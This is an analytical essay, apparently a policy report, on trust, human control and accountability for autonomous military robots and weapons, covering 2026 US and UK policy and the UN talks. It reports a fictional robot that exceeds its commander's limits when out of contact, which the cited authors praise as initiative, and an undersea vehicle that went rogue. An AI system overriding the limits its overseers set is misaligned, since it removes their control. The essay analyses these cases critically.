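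### Trust in a task

These stages make sense only if soldiers can trust a robot to do one thing and not another. In *Coming to Terms*, an article for the aviation magazine *Vertiflite*, Newman (2020) argues that people should always judge trust task by task. An uncrewed aircraft might take off, cross open country and land in good weather without supervision. It may need supervision for a complicated task or in bad weather, but its operator is free for the rest of the flight. Newman therefore rejects "levels of autonomy" and classes each task as either supervised or unsupervised.

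On this view, engineers create automation, but only users can grant autonomy, by choosing not to supervise. A machine is also autonomous if a person could intervene but isn't watching. So if the soldier with the tablet falls asleep, the robot becomes autonomous even though nobody decided it should. This view describes failed supervision well, but it makes autonomy a poor guide to what the robot can do, since its software may behave the same way whether the soldier is asleep or awake.

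Trust in a robot depends on its mission as well as its task. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a drone that reliably finds and kills enemies. A unit fighting another army might trust it, while peacekeepers might not. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A weapon that holds fire when civilians are near may strike less reliably but be more ethical. A company that measures only how many armed people its robot finds would miss this ethical difference.

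Tasks are not fully separate, however, because they share equipment. If the robot uses one camera to drive, to search and to label people, mud on the lens can spoil all three.

Newman also calls "trust but verify" a contradiction. He argues that people who trust a machine have no need to check it, and should supervise it again only when they have a reason to stop trusting it. But the company's triggers depend on somebody continuing to check. A soldier can let the robot drive and still read its log every morning. Without the log, the soldier might never learn of a reason to stop trusting the robot.

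### Turning autonomy up and down

Moving through the stages takes months, and commanders approve each one. Variable autonomy lets the operator raise or lower the robot's autonomy within minutes. On a quiet night, the operator might let the robot drive and search, then take over the cameras when a crowd appears. The tests should determine the most autonomy the operator can choose, and the operator can always choose less.

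The UK Ministry of Defence based its case for variable autonomy on the limits of human attention. Its 2018 concept note says people can hold about seven items in working memory, but only two or three if the items keep changing. British Army doctrine therefore advises commanders to have no more than five subordinate groups. An army with many more robots than soldiers can't give each robot constant attention, so the Ministry wanted operators to "park" robots on low-risk jobs that suit machines. Grouping robots also helps. In trials, operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones when each swarm appeared as a single object.

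These savings depend on reliability. The Ministry noted that when each operator has more robots, trust falls rapidly if the automation becomes less reliable, and that distrust adds to the operator's workload. A soldier who has parked four robots and sees one drive into a ditch may start checking all four, which parking them was meant to make unnecessary.

The Ministry also wanted different people to use the same robot within preset limits. Someone on watch in an operations room might be allowed to point an aircraft's camera briefly but not to fly the aircraft. The company could apply this to its own stages, so that a newcomer's tablet might offer only remote driving, while an experienced operator's also shows proposed targets.

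### The commander's limits

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people command robots rather than control them. The proposal is based on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, but let them choose the method. Robots would receive the same kind of orders.

They think that "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons, is too narrow for war. They define it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Such oversight requires a communication link that an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to human speed. It also doesn't match how armies assign responsibility, since a colonel is responsible for a battalion without being able to stop each soldier from firing.

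In a fictional example, an unarmed ground robot carries an unconscious soldier to surgery because enemy air defences make an air rescue too dangerous. The robot's software offers three routes, and the commander picks one partly under trees. The commander orders the robot to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

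On the way, the robot raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The robot messages the commander, but the message fails because the robot is in a dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves. The wounded soldier reaches the hospital.

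In the view of Hepworth and colleagues, the robot acted as a good human subordinate would have when it exceeded a limit to serve the commander's purpose. They describe the commander as having "functional confidence" that the robot will do a particular job within set bounds. They don't call this mutual trust, because a machine can't trust anyone.

The story illustrates the model but can't show that it works, because its authors chose the ending. Hepworth and colleagues nonetheless cite it, along with recent advances in AI, to revise a 2020 assessment by R. J. Bunker. Bunker had judged that machines could only partly follow a commander's intent or use disciplined initiative, and they change both answers to yes.

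The broken limit in the story also matters very little, because on a 40-minute journey a 7 per cent delay is only 48 seconds longer than a 5 per cent delay. For the robot on the road, the equivalent limit would be "ask before firing". If the robot could relax that limit whenever a message failed, it would have full autonomy in firing whenever the enemy jammed its radio, and approval afterwards could not undo the shooting of a farmer. Hepworth and colleagues do want robots to stay within certified bounds. For an armed robot, those bounds would have to separate limits it may exceed when out of contact from limits it may never exceed.

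### The handler

Wood compares opaque AI systems, whose workings people can't fully follow, to combat dogs. A handler can't see why a dog does what it does, but has trained with it, knows what is likely to make it misbehave and decides when to let it off the leash. Wood argues that soldiers should handle AI systems the same way, starting while engineers are still training the software. They would see the system's data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it themselves. In the field, they would refuse to use it where it seemed too dangerous, and would answer for what it did. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

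The model relies on familiarity more than on technical explanations. Wood points out that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes that owners aren't always better at predicting what the animals will do. The concession is serious because a soldier beside an armed robot needs accurate predictions. Wood accepts that some technical knowledge would help. The Marines at Camp Lejeune who thought they had trained their robot didn't clearly trust it more than the others, but that experiment didn't test whether they could predict its mistakes. Wood describes the model as a sketch and leaves the practical details to later work.

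A fault in networked software can affect every robot that runs it, whereas a frightened dog endangers the people near it. Soldiers may also become too attached to a machine meant to protect them. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One suggested remedy is to pair handlers with the software rather than the vehicle, so that a unit can lose the vehicle without the handler losing a partner. Staffing could be a bigger obstacle, because a handler who follows one system from training to repair will have little time for the four or five others that an army might want the same soldier to run.

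### A flooded road

Suppose the robot has guarded its dry road for 200 nights without a serious mistake, and the army now lets it fire without approval. Then the river floods, and several hundred villagers come up the road in the dark, knee-deep in water, carrying poles and bundles. The software has never encountered anything similar. The UK Ministry of Defence observed in 2018 that machines tend to fail when a problem is very different from their training data, while people can usually respond at least imperfectly.

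Meaningful human command, a term Kate Devitt introduced in 2023, depends heavily on the orders a commander gives beforehand. "Do not fire if there is water on the road" would protect the villagers even if the radio link failed, as long as the robot can detect water. "Protect the camp and avoid harming civilians" might not, because the robot would have to recognise civilians in an unfamiliar scene. Devitt proposed that commanders leave instructions in advance, much as patients do for their doctors. Such instructions work best in situations someone has foreseen.

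A handler can respond to the flood without having foreseen it. One who had seen the robot mislabel people standing in puddles during training would stop the gun from firing as the water rose. A handler without that experience could still apply Wood's general warning that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment. But the handler has to be awake, see the road and have a working link, and after 200 uneventful nights may be busy with something else. A flood is also easy to notice, whereas if the enemy has found a cloth that confuses the robot's cameras, the road will look normal and the handler may not notice anything wrong.

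The company could combine the models by letting a handler decide each evening whether to release the gun and giving the robot fixed limits for when contact fails. The safest limit would prevent the gun from firing without a link. The enemy could then disable the gun by jamming the link, so the troops would need another way to defend themselves.

### From approving to overseeing

People who build demanding systems expect something like this gradual release. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 interviews from March and April 2026 with senior practitioners in fields including telecommunications, banking, cars and defence. The study is about generative AI in software engineering, so it is not direct evidence of how soldiers treat robots. Nearly all the practitioners agreed that, for now, people should review AI output before anyone acts on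 it, but many expected people to move to monitoring the AI and intervening only occasionally. A consultant who works on undersea robots wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grows.

The only interviewee working in defence was a senior architect of surveillance systems. His country's law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out a move to mere oversight. He thought the law, rather than the technology, was the real constraint and would change rapidly in an active conflict. This is one person's forecast, but it describes armed systems gaining autonomy because a war has started, without new evidence that they are reliable.

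Bosch and colleagues suggest that organisations run into danger when they give AI more authority than their testing, data, safeguards and supervision can support, and that safeguards well beyond what the AI's authority requires cause needless friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. They also reject the idea that more autonomy is always better, so a company that stops widening its system's autonomy once the system can propose targets may have chosen the right level for its road.

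### What a supervised record hides

A robot's good record under supervision reflects both the soldier and the robot. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 drives without an accident, but a soldier takes over during 12 of them. Without the soldier, the robot might have crashed in all 12 or in none, since soldiers sometimes intervene needlessly. Engineers can replay those moments in simulation, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. If soldiers always correct the robot when it nears a ditch, the record also doesn't show whether it can recover by itself. And if they always take over in villages, the 1,000 drives are no evidence of how the robot drives there.

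Approvals can also mislead if an army counts vetoes as the robot's errors and everything else as a success. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the supervisor blocked 20 of the 50 wrong ones and 19 correct ones. The army would record 39 errors, fairly close to the true 50, but it would list the 30 errors that went ahead as successes. Engineers who used this record to retrain the software would teach the robot to repeat those mistakes. To get a better record, some soldiers could label the pictures before seeing the robot's labels, and investigators could check what a sample of the people were really carrying.

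### Taking back the controls

Going back a stage can also be dangerous, because a person has to take over when something is already wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence wanted automatic alerts to give people enough time to understand the situation, decide and act. If a soldier needs eight seconds to do this, a robot driving at 20 kilometres an hour will travel about 44 metres in that time. The software must either detect trouble from farther away than that or stop the robot by itself.

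People can also misunderstand what changing a setting will do, as the Patriot director did before the system shot down the F-18. So the soldier's tablet should always show which functions the robot controls and what will happen if the soldier changes one.

The person who takes over may also be out of practice. An engineering lead at a bank told Bosch and colleagues that employees who leave their core thinking to AI lose the ability to judge its output. Another interviewee said that senior engineers become much more productive with AI, while junior engineers lack the knowledge to check it and become less effective. These are impressions, not measurements. If soldiers are similar, the first crew, who learned to drive and search by hand, may supervise the robot better than replacements who have only approved its proposals. The company could have crews do everything by hand one night in ten so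 that they also practice outside emergencies.

### Skipping steps

The undersea consultant said that a $5 million vehicle "went rogue" after engineers extended its autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. It strayed off course after the third obstacle and continued until its kill switch stopped it. This happened in a controlled environment, with no enemy or weapon involved.

War would make the temptation much stronger. A company that expects an attack tonight won't wait for 299 correct labels. Its army could decide in peacetime which tests a commander may waive, and require a record of each waiver so that the next unit doesn't assume the robot passed. The triggers for going back a step are harder to protect, because people are needed to act on them. If the company has sent its drivers to other work because the robot drives itself, nobody will be free to take the controls when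 it leaves the track.

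## What governments and the public accept

Governments decide whether their armies may let a gun fire without a person's approval. A government could require a person to approve every attack, or let a weapon attack by itself once it has passed demanding enough tests. American policy is closer to the second approach. The Pentagon requires extensive testing of autonomous weapons but leaves open how closely a person must control them, and in 2026 its leaders have pushed for more autonomy.

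### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. It covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed supply robot, however autonomous. It also excludes mines.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive also counts a weapon as autonomous if a person can stop it but it otherwise chooses and attacks targets alone, and calls such weapons "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The robot on the road is therefore semi-autonomous as long as a soldier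 decides whom to shoot, even if it drives and searches by itself.

A Pentagon directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has to exercise that judgment at the moment of firing. A colonel who decides to put an autonomous gun on a road for one night is also exercising judgment. Much of the directive describes how officials approve weapons that attack without an operator's approval, which would be pointless if every attack needed that approval.

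Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it must break off the attack.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. An under secretary oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Depending on the threshold officials choose, a gun could provide "sufficient confidence" after 299 trials without a failure, or only after 2,995.

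The Pentagon also requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. The Patriot director whose order led to the F-18 shootdown in 2003 needed that information.

### Which guns need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the army fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The table shows how the rules apply to different versions of the robot.

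| Version of the robot | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| It has no weapon | Outside the directive | No |
| A soldier selects each target, and the gun has no other mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A soldier selects each target, but a switch lets the gun choose and shoot people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| The gun shoots people by itself unless a soldier stops it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
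| The gun defends a camp against a sudden drone attack by itself unless a soldier stops it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

The last version is exempt from senior review because it defends an occupied base against equipment, which the Pentagon calls "materiel targets". Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed ones on operations. The Phalanx gun qualifies when it shoots at missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic jammers, are also exempt.

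These exemptions make sense when an attack leaves no time for a human decision, and exempt weapons still have to pass tests. But a weapon that targets equipment can kill people inside it. Patriot resembles the exempt weapons because it defends bases against missiles under human supervision, and in 2003 it killed three airmen in friendly aircraft.

An autonomous weapon needs a new review if changes to its software, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. An army would probably need a new review to move a gun approved for a dry road to a flooded village. Review helps less if a river floods the road overnight while the gun is in place, because it covers the conditions in which the army intends to use the gun.

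Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies and procedures for autonomous weapons, but called it an inadequate response to their ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The Harvard clinic argued that the directive could make the weapons easier to develop. Both criticisms are consistent with the directive's text, which sets conditions for building autonomous weapons but doesn't ban any type.

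### An overdue revision

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, wrote a commentary on its replacement, the first major update in over a decade. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

The deadline passed on 3 September. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reported late that month that the Pentagon hadn't released the revision. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have done so by early December either, so the 2023 text is still the public policy.

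The revision has to follow the memorandum, which requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some it wasn't meant for. This is a demanding standard for a gun that engineers have tested on two kilometres of dry road. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed".

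The White House therefore wants both reliability and human control, but its definition of control is weak. A soldier who switches off a robotic gun after seeing that it has shot a farmer meets the definition, because the soldier has monitored the result and taken corrective action.

The revision may also change which systems count as autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. At present, a soldier who approves whatever a targeting program proposes officially counts as the one selecting the targets. The CSIS proposal would make officials examine the program as well as the weapon it directs. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a smaller update but also sees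 disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

Congress may write its own rules. Three days after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also reports progress in the Senate, though a panel's vote doesn't bind the Pentagon.

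### When AI initiates actions

In April 2026, before Trump ordered the revision, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how US forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the change. Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it that June in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

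In targeting, an "action" that AI initiates need not be an attack. It could be sending a drone to take a second look at a building, or moving a target up a list. The sentence about monitoring therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a human would only be on the loop for the decision to kill. The sentence about completely autonomous systems goes further, but it describes something that may become necessary and doesn't authorise any particular weapon.

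The doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that forces must avoid depending too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Joint Staff said the main changes were the chapter on AI and a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm. The doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether the doctrine reflected lessons from that war.

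A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions," that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the official described more human control than the directive requires. The Pentagon could stop keeping a human in the loop without breaking its own published policy, provided the weapons passed the required tests and reviews.

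The justification for the change, an enemy's speed, is also different from both human control and proven autonomy. It is a reason to want a weapon that works without people, but it doesn't show that such a weapon exists. A slow but careful army may lose, but supporters of the change still need to know how often the faster weapon attacks the wrong target.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, an American AI company that supplies the Pentagon, has argued that AI isn't ready for use in fully autonomous weapons. It provides models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used them in operations against Iran. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic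 mass surveillance.

On 27 February, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's position, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Arms Control Today describes the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March as coercive and unprecedented.

According to Bloomberg's summary, Anthropic opposes autonomous weapons because it thinks that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Good enough test results could answer the argument about reliability, and the word "yet" suggests that the company agrees. But they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a human should decide however well the machine performs.

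Anthropic's view of its own technology deserves some weight, because developers see failures that customers don't. But it isn't a measured failure rate for any weapon, and it doesn't apply equally to all military software. The Phalanx has fired by itself for decades without a modern AI model, and the case for trusting it depends on its record and its narrow task.

The Pentagon could agree that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and still demand "any lawful use", because the demand is about who makes that judgment. Under Hegseth's policy, the military decides when a model is reliable enough, while Anthropic wanted its own safeguards to remain in force.

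In a June memorandum, the White House extended the government's side of this argument to all suppliers. It told agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Troops have good reason to want this because they could die if a supplier switched off their gun during an attack. But if the manufacturer discovers that an update makes the gun misidentify shovels as rifles, it has to persuade officials before it can disable the gun.

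### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners issued a schedule on 30 November. They intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October.

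Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. The planners wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

The command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The emphasis on speed, scale and cost creates pressure to field weapons before testers have finished, though these goals don't conflict with reliability in principle. The command's name also makes the machines sound more independent than they will be, because people steer many "unmanned" systems remotely.

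The planners also wanted to give the services direction on career fields for robotics by 4 December. This could improve human control, because soldiers who spend a career with robots would have more time to learn when to doubt them. Patriot crews, by contrast, often changed jobs before they became proficient.

### Britain reconsiders

The British standard, set out in a defence publication of November 2024, is "appropriate human oversight". An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares it with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Oversight can mean approving each attack or merely watching, so the British phrase doesn't specify how much control is enough either.

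In mid-2026 British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, Semafor reported, citing the *Financial Times*. One official argued that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates. No British decision appears to have become public by early December.

The official's argument, much like the one in the American doctrine, is a reason to expect faster enemy weapons, but it doesn't give a British soldier any reason to believe that a British weapon will identify people correctly. An enemy who doesn't care about human control may not care much about testing either, and an army that copies that enemy could field a weapon that endangers its own troops. Semafor also quotes a senior US special operations officer who wanted troops to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where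 we intend it to be delivered".

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their standard for human involvement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It adds "control" to the American wording but still allows the required amount of human involvement to vary. A sailor who can switch off the gun might be enough on a ship under missile attack, while the same standard could require a soldier to approve every shot on a village road.

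Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules would be binding. They reached consensus only after dropping some important requirements from the text. IANS, citing the *Washington Post* and Human Rights Watch, reported that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The words "predictable" and "reliable" were also removed.

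These deletions affect both grounds for trust. A government could require human review because it doubts that weapons are reliable enough, or require reliability because it doubts that people can review targets in time. Removing both requirements leaves less basis for trust. The two governments may still impose such requirements on themselves, as the United States does with testing, but other countries would then have to trust their word.

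The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

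About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty under which the talks were held has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure. The lack of a binding agreement is therefore a poor guide to what most governments want. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, though supporting a general call is easier for a government than accepting binding limits on its own weapons.

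The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people. Better testing could take a weapon out of the first group. But the ICRC's proposal would still ban a gun that chose by itself to shoot people, however long its track record. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, takes a similar position and would also ban weapons that humans can't meaningfully control.

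### Who answers for the farmer

Many critics think reliability is the wrong thing to ask for because it can't provide accountability. Suppose the gun has passed every test and shoots only one in 10,000 harmless people, and then it kills a farmer. The engineers met the standard, the officials reviewed the evidence, the commander stayed within the approved conditions, and the operator had no time to stop the shot. Everyone did their job, so it's hard to find anyone to blame.

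Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office have both raised concerns about accountability. Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. Greater reliability can even make it harder to blame anyone. A commander who uses a gun that fails once in ten encounters is plainly reckless, but one who uses a gun that fails once in 10,000 may not be.

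Defenders of the weapons reply that commanders remain responsible for what they deploy. The new targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, and for following the law of war. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take "appropriate care". The White House memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about privacy, free speech and civil liberties.

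That reply is incomplete, because the farmer can die even when a commander takes appropriate care. The commander then has to explain what happened, but an inquiry may fairly conclude that nobody deserves punishment. That outcome will not satisfy people who want someone to answer for the decision to kill this particular farmer.

A better version of the reply holds commanders responsible for choosing to use the gun. If its record shows an error rate of one in 10,000, the commander can estimate the chance that it will shoot at least one harmless person during its time on the road. Investigators can then ask whether the danger to the camp justified that risk and whether a human sentry would have been safer. The record doesn't provide accountability by itself, but it makes these questions much easier to answer than they would be for an untested weapon.

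Human control doesn't guarantee accountability either. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 seems to have decided to fire, but it had followed its procedures, so no one was obviously to blame. The result could be similar if a soldier approves a shot because the robot has labelled a farmer as armed. The main difference from full autonomy is that investigators can question the soldier about the decision.

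Besides identifying targets correctly, armed forces must by law avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Even if a gun correctly identified a fighter, shooting him in a crowded market could be unlawful. Trials that count only correct identifications wouldn't detect this failure, and the commander would have to prevent it by deciding where the gun may operate.

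Some opponents would reject the weapons even if all these problems were solved. Guterres calls them "morally repugnant". People who think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person will still object if an officer accepts responsibility.

### What citizens can judge

Semafor's item on Britain included a chart of citizens' views in Germany, France, the United States, Canada and the UK on whether AI or humans should power weapons. That choice is too broad to test whether human control or proven full autonomy is a ground for trust. Someone might object to a robot that chooses which villagers to shoot but welcome a gun that stops missiles from hitting a ship, even though both fire by themselves. Others might accept AI that finds targets but want a person to approve the attack, as many soldiers do.

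A more useful poll would describe one weapon and one task, then randomly vary whether a person approves each attack and whether the weapon has passed independent tests. It would also have to give the weapon's error rate, since respondents who read only that it is "reliable" may assume it never shoots a civilian.

Public trust in military robots may depend entirely on the institutions responsible for them. The White House calls the US military one of the most trusted institutions in American life and attributes this trust to an unbroken chain of command and accountability. The British Army's similar chain of trust runs through soldiers and regulators. If public trust works this way, a military scandal could make people reject even a good weapon.

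Citizens who want to check for themselves have limited material. Anyone can read in Directive 3000.09 which weapons need senior approval, but the new targeting doctrine is not public, even though it is unclassified. When Bloomberg reported on it in June 2026, the latest public edition was from 2018.
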